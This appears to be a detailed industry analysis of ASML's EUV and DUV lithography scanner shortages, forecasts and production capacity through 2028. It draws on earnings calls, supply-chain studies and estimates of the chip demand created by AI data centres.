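ASML's shipments support its claim that EUV scanners were among the products in short supply. In April 2022 Wennink said the company was running at maximum capacity and expected to ship around 55 EUV scanners that year, and it shipped 54. In the first quarter ASML shipped nine but recognised revenue on three, a sign that it relied heavily on fast shipments to serve waiting customers.

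Wennink's estimate that output would have to rise by at least 50% is harder to apply to EUV, because he may have meant either the number of machines or their value. Only 42 of the 286 new lithography systems ASML sold in 2021 were EUV scanners, so an estimate based on the number of machines would mainly reflect DUV. EUV would matter much more in an estimate based on value, since it brought in almost half of that year's lithography sales.

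Buyers seemed ready to wait. Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said the company would build fabs even if it lacked machines, because the empty buildings could stand ready until ASML caught up. Intel later postponed its Ohio fab and cancelled the one in Magdeburg. Gelsinger may well have meant what he said, but buyers can drop plans they make during a boom, so those plans don't amount to firm demand.

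### The 60% claim

The 60% figure came up on ASML's April 2022 call, when Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank asked how long customers waited for DUV scanners. He estimated that ASML had about 500 on order and was shipping about 60 a quarter. Wennink replied that the backlog was slightly larger, and that a DUV scanner ordered then would arrive in the second half of 2023. ASML could ship only about 60% of the DUV scanners that customers wanted in 2022, and Wennink expected raising DUV capacity by 20% to 25% to take at least two more years.

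Shilov (2022), in *ASML*, quotes Wennink as referring to DUV, but the headline applies the 60% figure to orders for chipmaking tools in general. A reader who knows ASML mainly for EUV could easily mistake it for an EUV figure.

That mistake would greatly change estimates of demand. If the 55 EUV scanners ASML planned to ship had been 60% of demand, customers would have wanted about 92 and gone without 37. Wennink said nothing to support a shortage that large, and it would make it harder to explain why, in 2023, other chipmakers took few if any of the six or seven scanners that customers postponed.

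The two estimates also can't be combined to find EUV demand. ASML planned to ship 55 EUV and about 240 DUV scanners in 2022, or 295 in total. If output had to be 50% higher to satisfy everyone, total demand was about 443. If 240 DUV scanners were 60% of DUV demand, customers wanted 400 of those. That leaves 43 for EUV, fewer than the 55 ASML planned to ship. This result is meaningless because both estimates were rough and the 50% was a minimum.

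### From April to October 2026

In April 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the bottleneck. He was describing an aim, and didn't say how many scanners customers wanted or whether ASML could supply them all.

In the same month he said that demand for chips was outpacing supply, according to RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026). Chips can be scarce even when scanners are not. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, said ASML should be able to ship 60 low-NA scanners in 2026, which would be 36% more than the 44 it sold in 2025. RTÉ gives the increase as 25%, but it compares the 60 with all 48 EUV scanners sold that year.

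By July ASML had raised its 2026 plan to about 65 EUV scanners, and Fouquet said that higher output had allowed it to meet customers' requests for additional systems. He didn't mention any customers receiving fewer than they wanted.

On 14 October ASML said that its current supply plans for 2027 and 2028, which already included capacity increases, would not fully meet demand. "Customers are asking us every single day to get more tools," Fouquet said, Jacob reports. ASML didn't say how large the shortfall would be or how much of it was in EUV, but its low-NA EUV scanners for 2027 were almost sold out.

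The October statement also does not cover 2026, but ASML's forecasts for total sales that year offer some indirect evidence. In April it expected €36–40 billion, in July €43–45 billion and in October €44–45 billion. The midpoint rose by €6 billion from April to July but by only €0.5 billion from July to October, even though customers were asking for more machines. ASML may have had little left to sell for delivery in 2026, but a forecast made in October would normally change less anyway, because most of the year is over.

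Fouquet also said that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor. This seems to conflict with what ASML has acknowledged, that Zeiss's capacity limits the number of systems ASML can produce. Both could be true if Zeiss can make enough optics for ASML's current plans but not for many more scanners.

ASML appears to have made no newer public statement about unmet demand as of mid-November 2026. The Dutch trade publication Link Magazine, in an article on ASML's annual Suppliers' Day, reports that the company expects its roughly 900 product suppliers to respond flexibly to changes in volume. The article gives no figure for a shortage.

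### TSMC's July remark and TD Cowen's estimate

TSMC, ASML's largest low-NA customer, sounded much less worried. TSMC held its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) on 16 July, the day after ASML reported its results. Wendell Huang, the finance chief, said TSMC always works with its tool suppliers well in advance. "Thus, we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans," he said.

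He was talking about tool suppliers in general. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley raised EUV more directly by asking whether TSMC worried that competitors would take more of ASML's delivery slots. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, talked about technology, manufacturing and customer trust, but did not address the slots.

Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, estimated that TSMC could get 38 of ASML's 88 EUV scanners in 2027 and might need about 45. (The 88 may include a few high-NA machines, since ASML planned about 85 low-NA scanners for that year.) TSMC would then be seven scanners short, or about 16% of what it needs. If every other buyer were short by the same proportion, total demand would be about 104 scanners, 16 more than ASML could deliver. But Sankar's estimate of need covers only TSMC, and other buyers could be much better or worse supplied.

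His estimate and Huang's remark can both be right. If ASML told TSMC to expect 38 scanners, TSMC would have planned its fabs around 38. TSMC could then truthfully say that it saw no bottleneck to its plans, even if it would have bought 45 had they been available.

TSMC can also get more from the scanners it owns. It was converting equipment from its 5-nanometre production to make 3-nanometre chips, and raising productivity across its fabs. Upgrades could also help. In its July results interview, ASML (2026) said that strong demand for upgrades had raised second-quarter revenue from installed machines to €2.8 billion, €300 million more than it expected. If TSMC had 140 EUV scanners, making each of them 5% faster would add as much capacity as seven more of the same kind.

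Timing may also explain part of the difference. Huang and Sankar gave their views in July, when ASML was still saying it had met customers' requests, and demand may have risen by October. On 15 October, the day after ASML's warning, TSMC kept its 2026 investment plan at $60–64 billion. This suggests the warning didn't disrupt TSMC's plans for 2026, but it is weak evidence of how many scanners TSMC wanted for 2027.

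It is also possible that TSMC will get all the scanners it wants but other chipmakers will not get enough. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have been booking ASML's capacity too, and Elon Musk's proposed TeraFab project could become another large buyer.

TSMC's other remarks show that it does run into equipment shortages. Wei said on the July call that chip testers were in short supply and that TSMC sometimes spends more to buy "bottleneck tools". In April he said TSMC was trying to bring in all the equipment it could, but that "our supply is very tight". Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex* links this remark to toolmakers' limited capacity, though Wei may have meant TSMC's own supply of chips.

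The most likely explanation is that TSMC had already based its plans on the number of scanners it expected to receive, so Huang's remark is only weak evidence against a shortage.

### What each speaker knows and stands to gain

ASML knows its own capacity better than anyone else and sees orders and forecasts from all the main buyers. It knows much less about how many of the forecasted scanners its customers will be ready to install.

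Wei described the same problem with TSMC's customers. He said he believed each of them was telling the truth about its demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans aggressively. TSMC therefore makes its own judgement of total demand and checks the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. ASML faces a similar difficulty with competing foundries, so its total for unmet demand could include scanners that the market would never need.

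ASML also had reasons to announce a shortage. It had just agreed on higher prices with its main customers and was asking them for large deposits, and some investors doubted that the AI boom would last. News of a shortage could also lead chipmakers to order earlier, which would make demand look even stronger. But Fouquet had to admit that ASML would miss a goal he had publicly set six months before, and customers who can't get enough scanners have more reason to design chips that need fewer EUV layers. The warning is therefore believable evidence that demand exceeds planned output, but a poor guide to the size of the gap.

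TSMC had reasons to play down a scanner shortage. It wants companies such as Nvidia to trust that it can expand, so that they don't take orders to Samsung or Intel. It was probably also negotiating scanner prices with ASML, and had little to gain by sounding desperate. But it did acknowledge other shortages. Wei described the gap between demand for TSMC's advanced chips and its ability to supply them as "very big", and said that the company's packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth.

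Sankar had less at stake than either company in how scarce scanners seemed, but as an outsider he had to estimate both how many scanners TSMC needed and how many it was allocated. An error of a few scanners in each estimate could eliminate the gap between them or double it.

### Why a shortage in 2027 says little about 2024 and 2025

The October warning is about deliveries in 2027 and 2028, so it isn't evidence that customers were waiting for scanners in 2024 or 2025. In those years, ASML could probably have delivered more low-NA machines than it sold.

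Demand can overtake capacity within two years even while capacity is growing. Suppose ASML could deliver 60 low-NA scanners in 2025 and customers wanted 44, but in 2027 it could deliver 85 and customers wanted 100. ASML would have 16 to spare in 2025 and be 15 short in 2027.

ASML's statements in 2025 fit this pattern. That July, Fouquet said the company was preparing for growth in 2026 but could not confirm it, according to CNA's *ASML says it may not achieve 2026 growth*. Dassen said chipmakers building factories in the United States were delaying decisions until they knew more about tariffs. He said a 30% tariff could raise the price of a high-end machine from €250 million to €325 million. If other customers had been waiting for EUV scanners, these delays would have mattered much less to ASML.

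Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* (2025) shows that ASML was still cautious that October. ASML expected 2026 sales to be at least as high as in 2025, with EUV sales growing and DUV sales falling because of weaker Chinese demand. The total sales forecast therefore made the outlook for EUV seem weaker than it was. Even so, ASML was not yet warning of a shortage, and the record EUV orders came only in the last quarter of 2025.

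### Why the 2023 reversal matters

In April 2022 ASML expected demand to exceed supply well into 2023. (The title of eeNews Europe's *Lithography equipment in short supply through 2023 says ASML* (2022) extends this to the whole year.) The forecast was right for DUV, largely because Chinese chipmakers took the machines that others postponed, but it was right for EUV for only part of 2023. In July 2023 ASML cut its EUV forecast, mainly because customers wanted their scanners later.

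ASML was probably right about the shortage in April 2022. It was less reliable about how long the shortage would last, because that depended on its customers' fabs and on the market for chips. The same is true of its October 2026 warning. If a reversal again took 15 months, it would come in January 2028, too late to affect most deliveries in 2027 but early enough to affect almost all of those in 2028. One earlier case isn't enough to predict the timing of another, but ASML's claim about 2027 is clearly safer than its claim about 2028, because customers had already ordered most of the scanners due in 2027.

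Fouquet said in October that ASML was receiving many orders for 2028 as well, but customers could still postpone those deliveries.

Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said that difficulty in financing AI projects or a lack of electricity for data centres could hurt ASML. Either could lead AI companies to buy fewer chips and chipmakers to delay new scanners. Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then. Even a temporary dip could leave ASML with unused delivery slots in 2028 instead of a shortage.

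Analysts at Bernstein Research saw no sign of a correction on 16 November 2026 and raised their forecasts for spending on chipmaking equipment from 2026 to 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft ASML auf 'Outperform'* (2026). But a downturn could now be harder to see coming because ASML no longer publishes its quarterly bookings, which fell sharply in 2023, months before it cut its EUV forecast.

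## How expected demand sets later capacity

A weak demand forecast in one year can cause a shortage of scanners in the next. In 2021 ASML had enough people and floor space to build 50 EUV scanners, and its customers wanted more than it could deliver, but it sold only 42 because it was short of modules. It had cut its orders to suppliers in 2020, when chipmakers expected to need fewer scanners.

### The 2020 cut and the missing modules of 2021

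Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, explained the shortage on the company's January 2021 results call (ASML, 2021). In the second and third quarters of 2020, an important foundry customer told ASML that its main client for 3-nanometre chips had been blacklisted. The foundry couldn't ship to that client, so it would need fewer EUV scanners in 2021. Another large customer delayed its technology roadmap, which pushed its need for scanners back by a year. ASML lowered its plan for 2021 and told its suppliers it would need fewer lenses and lasers.

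ASML named neither customer. The foundry was probably TSMC, since ASML said on the same call that TSMC had greatly changed the number of machines it wanted for 2021 several times during 2020. The blacklisted client was probably Huawei, because an analyst on the October 2020 call had asked what losing Huawei would mean for chipmakers. The other customer is harder to identify. Its delayed roadmap would fit Intel, which had production problems at the time according to *ASML smashes sales record after shipping 100th EUV system*, but ASML declined to discuss individual companies.

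The effect on orders was visible by October, when ASML (2020) reported net orders for only four EUV scanners in the third quarter. It forecast that EUV revenue would grow by around 20% in 2021. Wennink expected some of the lost demand to return later through other customers. An early sign of this came that same month, when Samsung's vice-chairman, Lee Jae-yong, visited ASML's headquarters to secure EUV scanners, according to The Elec.

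By January 2021 customers had changed their minds, and ASML raised its forecast for EUV growth to 30%. Its suppliers could not catch up in time, which Wennink called "supply chain limitations by design". He said it took 20 months from the start of module production to the installation of the scanner, so modules begun in January would become working scanners in about September 2022. ASML thought it might get one or two extra machines out of its supply chain by the end of 2021, but not five or ten.

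The table compares orders, forecasts and capacity for 2021. The first two figures are ASML's euro amounts converted to numbers of scanners at the 2020 average price of €144 million.

| For 2021 | EUV scanners |
|---|---|
| Orders in hand in October 2020 for delivery in 2021 | about 28 |
| ASML's sales forecast in October 2020 | about 37 |
| ASML's sales forecast in January 2021 | about 40 |
| Sold | 42 |
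| People and floor space | 50 |

ASML had ordered more modules than its customers' firm orders required. Wennink said in October that simply following orders was "never going to work", because a scanner took closer to 18 months to build than the 12 analysts assumed. He added that ASML was organising its supply chain for 45 to 50 systems, but would leave itself room somewhere between its expected sales and that maximum.

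In January, David Mulholland of UBS said he had understood that ASML would pay for the full capacity itself, even if the demand never came. Wennink replied that ASML had never promised to. It had ordered a buffer above what customers said they needed, but not enough for 50 scanners.

The shortage was partly ASML's choice. With a 40% gross margin on EUV systems, ten more scanners would have cost about €860 million to build. ASML had €4.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2020 and was about to resume buying back shares. It could have afforded to build the scanners but didn't want to risk being left with unused modules. In *Why ASML isn't going full-throttle on EUV this year*, van Gerven estimates that ASML's EUV sales in 2021 could have been perhaps close to €1 billion higher, which is about seven scanners.

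Assuming a lead time of 18 months instead of a year also halves the estimated queue in the order book at the end of 2022, from about a year's sales to about half a year's.

### A supply limit caused by an earlier forecast

ASML's capacity in a given year is the smaller of two quantities:

capacity = min(scanners that ASML's people and buildings can assemble, sets of modules that suppliers deliver in time)

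In 2021, customers wanted 50 EUV scanners, but ASML could deliver only about 42 because it didn't have enough modules. Supply therefore limited shipments that year, but the module shortage was itself a result of customers' weak demand forecasts in 2020.

The total of 42 therefore understates what ASML could have delivered if its customers had kept to their original plans. Its output in 2022 supports this. ASML told analysts in January 2021 that it was prepared to build 50 scanners in 2022, and it shipped 54 that year, although fast shipments probably added a few. Its suppliers could evidently produce about 50 sets of modules a year once ASML ordered them. However, they had an extra year to prepare for 2022, so they may not have been able to produce that many in 2021.

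### The plan for 90 scanners a year

The shortage encouraged ASML to plan for much more capacity. Bits&Chips' *ASML hints at 60 billion euros in sales by 2030* reports that ASML gave investors a detailed update on demand and capacity in 2021, but within about a year new market intelligence led it to look for ways to expand further. In November 2022, ASML announced plans for capacity to make 90 low-NA EUV and 600 DUV systems a year by 2025 or 2026 (Wennink, 2022, *Megatrends, wafer demand and capacity plans to support future growth*). It also planned capacity for 20 high-NA scanners a year by 2027 or 2028.

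A footnote on the slides says that these were "capacity plans, not shipment plans". ASML never promised to sell 90 scanners in 2025, so the 48 EUV systems on which it recognised revenue that year don't show that it missed its plan. A better comparison is its low-NA capacity in 2026, which is about 65 scanners, or about 25 fewer than the 90 planned for 2025.

Some of the demand behind the plan was fragile. ASML expected the chip market to add 780,000 wafers of monthly capacity each year, and expected governments' wish for domestic chipmaking and competition among foundries to add about 150,000 more. It acknowledged that the resulting duplication would leave about 10% of the world's wafer capacity inefficiently used by 2030.

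The slides also listed more than $300 billion of announced chipmaking projects, including $17 billion in Texas, $20 billion in Ohio and $17 billion in Germany. These three were evidently the fabs that Samsung and Intel later delayed or cancelled. They made up less than a fifth of the total, but they needed advanced scanners.

ASML had left itself room to slow down, saying in the slides that it would "embed flexibility to grow fast and adjust in down-cycle" and spread its investment over several years. In its financial review for 2025, ASML says that capacity planning continues and that it is working with suppliers to support a multi-year ramp. It seems to have stretched out the plan rather than abandoned it. ASML plans about 85 low-NA scanners for 2027 and has room for about 110 in 2028, so it should pass 90 roughly two years late.

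ASML's capital spending fell 24%, from €2.07 billion in 2024 to €1.57 billion in 2025, while its sales rose 16%. The drop alone doesn't show that ASML slowed its EUV expansion, though weak EUV orders might have led it to do so. The figures cover the whole company, including DUV, high-NA, offices and research. Spending on a building also normally falls once the building is finished, and this explanation has some support because ASML says the 110 scanners for 2028 will fit in its existing buildings.

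If ASML's buildings have room to produce 110 scanners a year, floor space is unlikely to be limiting it to about 65 in 2026. Because of long lead times, suppliers would have started many of the modules for scanners due in mid-2026 in late 2024 or early 2025, soon after ASML had told investors to expect fewer than 50 low-NA sales for 2025. Weak forecasts in 2024 may therefore have contributed to the 2026 limit, as weak forecasts in 2020 did to the 2021 limit. However, ASML raised its 2026 plan from 60 to about 65 scanners between April and July, so it must have kept some slack.

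Module orders are also a better explanation than buildings because spare modules are much more expensive to keep than spare floor space. ASML's 2022 plan added about €0.5 billion a year to capital spending for five years, or €2.5 billion in total, for EUV and DUV together. At ASML's overall gross margin, a scanner sold for €232 million costs about €110 million to make. If ASML had bought modules for 90 low-NA scanners in 2025 and sold 44, the 46 unsold machines would have tied up about €5 billion in a single year.

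In November 2022 ASML forecast total sales of €30–40 billion for 2025, and actual sales were €32.7 billion. It sold 44 low-NA scanners and 279 DUV systems that year, about half of the capacity it had planned for each type. More expensive machines and growing service and upgrade sales made up much of the difference. A sales forecast in euros can thus be right even when the scanner numbers behind it are far too high.

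### How a supplier weighs waiting against building early

Economists can estimate how cautious an equipment supplier is by looking at when it finishes its machines. *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) followed one large chipmaker and one of its main equipment suppliers for 18 months from January 1999. The chipmaker shared soft orders, which were forecasts of individual machine purchases that it could change or cancel without penalty. It cancelled 43 of 143 soft orders and changed the delivery date of 76 of the remaining 100.

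The supplier had to decide when to start building each machine. Starting early risked a cancelled order or a finished machine that nobody needed yet, while starting late risked a late delivery. The study describes the choice with an expected cost:

expected cost = p × c × (time spent building before a cancellation) + (1 − p) × [h × (time finished early) + g × (time finished late)]

Here p is the probability of cancellation, and c, h and g are the monthly costs of cancellation, holding a finished machine and delay. Nobody had measured these costs, so Cohen and colleagues inferred them. They assumed that the supplier was minimising its expected cost, and found the values that best explained when it finished its machines. With the cost of delay set to 1, they estimated the cost of cancellation at 2.1 and of holding at 3.0, so the supplier behaved as if finishing a month too early were three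 times as bad as finishing a month too late.

The researchers then used the model to simulate different contract terms. The supplier's average delay was a little under 0.4 months. A late-delivery fee that doubled the supplier's cost of delay would have cut the average by about 0.15 months. Halving both the holding cost and the cancellation cost would have cut it by about the same amount, which is slightly more than the two changes would have achieved separately. None of the single changes they tried eliminated the delay.

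These estimates depend heavily on the model. The supplier hadn't recorded when it started work, so the researchers had to infer the starting dates from the finishing dates. The model explained 40% of the variation in finishing times. A disorganised supplier could also have finished late, and the method would have treated the lateness as evidence of a low cost of delay.

### What happens after customers change their forecasts

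Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues also studied whether suppliers remember past forecasts. For *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (2005), they collected 3,031 orders that one of the largest chipmakers placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. Only 53.2% of the chipmaker's soft orders became firm. The researchers first estimated the probability that a soft order would become firm, then how long delivery took once it had, controlling for factors such as the machine's price, its technology and the requested lead time.

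Suppliers delivered later when the chipmaker had changed its forecasts more. Moving an order's delivery date by a month added about a quarter of a month to the expected lead time. Frequent date changes on earlier orders also slowed later ones. Cancellations had a similar effect, which was much stronger when demand for equipment exceeded supply, presumably because suppliers then had other customers for their capacity.

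The direction of the cancellation effect is more reliable than its size. In one place the paper reports that each additional percentage point of cancellations added 7.6 to 91.2 days to delivery, depending on the market and the earlier cancellation rate, but in another it gives 1.59 days for what appears to be the same change.

The chipmaker also seemed to respond to late deliveries by cancelling more often. The paper says a week's delay raised the likelihood of cancellation by 19 percentage points, but this misinterprets the 0.19 coefficient in its logit model, which implies a change of at most about five points.

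Terwiesch and colleagues describe the relationship between buyer and supplier as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both gain if the buyer forecasts honestly and the supplier trusts the forecast. But the buyer is tempted to exaggerate to secure capacity, and the supplier to wait for a firm order. Each responds to the other's past behaviour, so one bad year can lead to worse forecasts and slower deliveries in the next.

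### How far the two studies apply to ASML

The numbers from these studies don't apply to ASML's EUV business. The buyer in the larger study was powerful enough to cancel freely, and its machines averaged about $1.4 million in cost and five months in requested lead time. ASML sells EUV scanners for well over €200 million each to five main customers that have no other supplier, and it can insist on deposits and refuse orders. Both studies also rely on a single buyer's dealings during one boom and the start of the slump that followed.

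ASML faces the same basic problem. It must start modules before it knows how many scanners customers will take, and after the reversals of 2020, 2023 and 2024 it has reason to doubt their forecasts. But in 2020 it was less cautious than the supplier in the first study, which largely ignored soft orders. ASML prepared for about 40 scanners when it had firm orders for only about 28.

Cancellation by one customer is probably less costly for ASML than for the supplier in the first study, which built machines to one customer's specifications. Low-NA scanners are standard enough that ASML can often sell them to someone else. ASML's main risk is that several customers reduce their plans at once.

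Exaggerated forecasts should also be easier for ASML to spot, since it sees its customers' fab plans. *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003) finds that honest forecasting is more likely to last when exaggeration is easy to detect, companies value the long-term relationship and the industry is stable. ASML and its customers meet the first two conditions reasonably well, but the chip industry is not stable.

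### Why ASML builds less than customers forecast

Scanner sales swing more than chip sales because chipmakers keep their scanners for years. If chipmakers own 300 scanners and need 15% more capacity the next year, they buy 45. If demand for chips jumps and they need 30% more, they buy 90, which brings the total to 390. If growth then returns to 15%, they buy only about 58 the following year, even though demand for chips is still rising. A factory built to make 90 scanners a year would then have more than a third of its capacity unused.

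ASML also loses less than a normal supplier when it delivers late, because customers can't buy an EUV scanner elsewhere. In January 2021 it said it would meet in 2022 the demand it could not meet in 2021. The 2020 figures can be used to estimate how much less it loses. A scanner sold for €144 million and cost about €86 million to build, leaving €58 million of gross profit. Suppose, for illustration, that tying up money costs ASML 10% a year.

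Building an extra scanner that goes unsold for a year then costs about €8.6 million. If a customer would otherwise buy from a competitor, having the scanner ready earns ASML €58 million, so building it is worthwhile if the chance of a sale is at least 13%. If the customer would instead wait a year, having it ready only brings the €58 million forward, which is worth €5.8 million, so the chance of a sale has to be at least 60%. As the only supplier, ASML has good reason to build fewer scanners than customers say they want.

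The required probability falls if ASML expects the shortage to last for years. A customer who has to wait then takes a later delivery slot that another customer would have used, so an extra scanner adds to total sales instead of only making one sale happen sooner. Any risk that unsold modules will become obsolete raises the required probability. This was a concern in 2021, because ASML was about to replace the NXE:3400C with the NXE:3600D.

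ASML's calculation leaves out what its customers lose by waiting. Terwiesch and colleagues cite an industry estimate that, around 2000, each hour's delay in installing a fab's capacity cost more than $100,000. That comes to over $70 million a month, several times the hypothetical €8.6 million cost to ASML of holding a scanner for a year. Even if one late scanner delays only part of a fab, customers would often gain by paying ASML to build early.

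### Commitments that would change ASML's decision

A customer could pay ASML about 6% of a scanner's price for each year it delayed taking a finished machine. In the example above, this fee would cover ASML's whole cost of building too early. The fee would have to be higher if the machine might become obsolete, and ASML would still need protection against a customer that never took its machine.

Deposits discourage cancellations more than delays. ASML was already moving customers to contracts with down payments in 2020, but customers still postponed scanners in 2023 and 2024.

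Cohen and colleagues suggest that buyers could share the risk by accepting and paying for machines before they need them. This is harder with EUV scanners because they need a finished clean room, but a chipmaker could pay for a scanner that stayed in storage. It could also pay for the modules that take longest to make, such as the optics, and decide later whether to order the full scanner. ASML could then keep more sets of optics in reserve and respond faster if demand rose.

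Forecasts could also give a range instead of a single number. The chipmaker in the two studies began doing this after seeing the results. A customer that expected to need between 10 and 15 scanners could make a binding commitment to buy 10 and pay a smaller fee to reserve modules for the other five.

ASML's suppliers would need commitments too. ASML expected its 2022 plan to require about €2 billion of investment across its supply chain. A supplier that doubts ASML's forecast has the same reason to hold back investment as ASML has when it doubts a chipmaker's forecast.

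## Estimates of maximum EUV output under takeoff-level demand

ASML plans to build about 65 low-NA EUV scanners in 2026, about 85 in 2027 and possibly 110 or more in 2028. It chose these numbers to match customers' forecasts, which were strong but probably far below takeoff-level demand. How many more it could build would depend mainly on how early customers asked for them and how much they would pay.

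### What past output says about the maximum

A year's output says different things about capacity depending on what limited it:

demand-limited year: output ≤ what ASML could have delivered
supply-limited year: output = what ASML could deliver with the notice it had

In 2024 ASML sold 42 low-NA scanners but could probably have built more, so that figure is only a lower bound on its capacity. In 2022 it shipped 54 EUV scanners, about as many as it could build with the modules it had ordered. If customers had asked in 2019 for 100 scanners for delivery in 2022, and had paid ASML to prepare, it might have shipped many more.

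The number of EUV scanners ASML can make therefore depends on how much notice it gets. It can add almost nothing to this month's output, a little to next year's and much more to output five years from now. Its output so far doesn't show how many it could make with several years' warning and customers who would pay almost any price.

Under more ordinary conditions, annual shipments grew from 18 scanners in 2018 to 54 in 2022, an average of 32% a year. ASML could probably have grown faster if it had not cut its module orders in 2020, although fast shipments inflated the 2022 total. Growth was also easier from such a small base. ASML took four years to add 36 scanners to its annual output, whereas 30% growth from 110 scanners a year would mean adding 33 in a single year.

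### 2027 and the modules already on order

Building a scanner takes about 20 months from the first work on its modules to a working machine. Modules started in mid-November 2026 would become working scanners in about July 2028, so output in 2027 depends almost entirely on modules that suppliers have already begun.

ASML can still add a few machines to its output at short notice. In *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*, Jacobs reports an earlier plan for at least 60 scanners in 2026, rising to at least 80 a year in the next phase. By July, ASML had raised those figures to about 65 and 85. If it made a late increase of about 8% again, as it did for 2026, output in 2027 would reach roughly 92 scanners.

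ASML originally described the figure of 85 scanners as a balance, not a maximum. On the July results call, transcribed in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Joe Quatrochi of Wells Fargo asked whether 85 was the most the supply chain could support. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, called it "the balance as we see it today" between what customers wanted and what ASML had asked of itself and its suppliers. Krish Sankar of TD Cowen asked whether 85 and 110 scanners would meet demand. Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, said they would, but added that demand was still changing.

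By October, demand had exceeded both figures. According to Jacob, ASML responded by looking for more capacity in 2028. It announced no similar effort for 2027, most likely because too little time was left to order many more modules. If so, the figure of 85 was a demand forecast in July but had become close to a real limit by October.

### 2028 and the existing buildings

For 2028, floor space and assembly speed matter more than modules, because ASML still has some months to order modules. ASML describes the 30% increase for 2027 as planned, but in July it was only "investigating" another 30% for 2028. Together, the two increases would raise low-NA output from 65 to about 110 scanners.

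Fouquet said both increases would fit into ASML's existing buildings. According to StatementDog's transcript, ASML is making room by moving prototypes and research machines out of its cabins, the clean-room stations where it assembles scanners, and by shortening the time each scanner spends in one. ANP's *ASML breidt productiecapaciteit uit om aan grote vraag te voldoen* quotes Dassen as saying that a few quarters earlier an EUV scanner took about 22 weeks to build, and that ASML was working towards 15 or 16.

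If each scanner occupies one cabin throughout assembly, annual output follows from a simple formula:

scanners per year = number of cabins × 52 / weeks per scanner

At 22 weeks per scanner, a cabin produces about 2.4 scanners a year. At 15.5 weeks, it produces about 3.4, or 42% more. Going from 65 scanners a year to 110 is a 69% increase, so faster assembly alone wouldn't be enough. ASML would need about 28 cabins to build 65 scanners at the old speed and about 33 to build 110 at the new one. It seems plausible that ASML could free five cabins from work on prototypes and research machines, although it hasn't said how many cabins it has.

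The 22-week cycle is five weeks longer than ASML's regular cycle of 17 weeks in 2023. The newer NXE:3800E may take longer to build. But ASML also had spare delivery slots in 2024 and 2025 and little reason to hurry, so some of the extra time may have been slack. Slow assembly in a demand-limited year is another reason not to treat that year's output as ASML's capacity.

ASML may make more than 110 EUV scanners in 2028. KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* reports that JPMorgan analysts learned of this after meeting Dassen in September. In October, Khaleej Times put the possible addition at perhaps a dozen, which would bring the 2028 total to about 122 scanners and, by the same arithmetic, require about 36 cabins. The extra scanners would almost certainly have to come from existing sites too, because ASML doesn't expect to complete the first phase of its new campus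 until 2029.

Growth of 30% a year doubles output in about 2.6 years:

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6

If ASML kept up this growth rate after 2028, it would build 143 low-NA scanners in 2029, 186 in 2030 and 242 in 2031. But the increases for 2027 and 2028 are probably easier than later ones would be. Dassen said that ASML and its suppliers had invested heavily in the items with the longest lead times, and were now getting as much as they could out of those investments. Once they have used up the spare capacity, further growth will require new investment.

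On the other hand, ASML raises its build rate from quarter to quarter, so it should be building faster at the end of 2028 than at the start. With steady growth of 30% a year, the rate at the end of 2028 would be about 14% above the year's average, or 125 scanners a year, so ASML would have to slow down to build only 110 in 2029.

### The Eindhoven campus

ASML broke ground on its second large Dutch campus, Brainport Industries Campus North, on 8 September 2026. ASML (2026) expects to complete the first phase in 2029, with production, logistics and offices for at least 3,000 employees, and the whole site could eventually hold 20,000. The campus will use what ASML calls a flow factory, a way of organising module production and installation that borrows from the car and aerospace industries.

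ASML hasn't published the number of scanners the first phase will add. CNA's *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion* says it will include clean-room space. At a cycle of 15.5 weeks, every ten additional cabins could produce about 34 scanners a year. Doubling output from 110 to 220 scanners a year would take about 33 more cabins, plus the people and modules to keep them in use.

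The 3,000 workplaces are mainly for teams moving from ASML's existing sites, so the first phase doesn't add 3,000 workers. The move frees space in Veldhoven, some of which ASML could use for production. The move may also slow work for a while, since moving a busy assembly line takes time.

IO+'s *ASML breaks ground on a 20,000-worker Eindhoven campus* (2026) describes the steps besides construction that add to the wait for a new site. The province granted a permit for the site's nitrogen emissions in March 2026, on condition that ASML improve nearby woodland. Six of nine landowners accepted the municipality's offer, and the remaining properties faced expropriation. Opponents filed four objections with the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court. The grid operator TenneT must extend a high-voltage station to supply the campus.

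Even with the permits in hand and €2.5 billion of government support for the region, the first staff won't move into ASML's Eindhoven campus until early 2028. A new site that ASML chose in 2027 would therefore be unlikely to add many scanners before 2030, and slow permits could delay it further. The later phases of the Eindhoven campus are a better prospect, because ASML already has the location and takeoff-level demand would give it a strong reason to build them early.

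### Patel's estimate of 200 gigawatts a year

In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that the EUV scanners installed by 2030 could print chips for about 200 gigawatts of new AI data centres a year.

Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation of AI chips, requires about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3-nanometre wafer passes through an EUV scanner about 20 times, so those wafers need about 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.

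He doesn't give the number of EUV passes per DRAM wafer, but the total implies about five. At that rate, memory accounts for around 40% of the EUV work needed to make an AI data centre's chips.

He then assumes that a scanner prints 75 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 591,000 passes a year
2,000,000 / 591,000 ≈ 3.4 scanners per gigawatt

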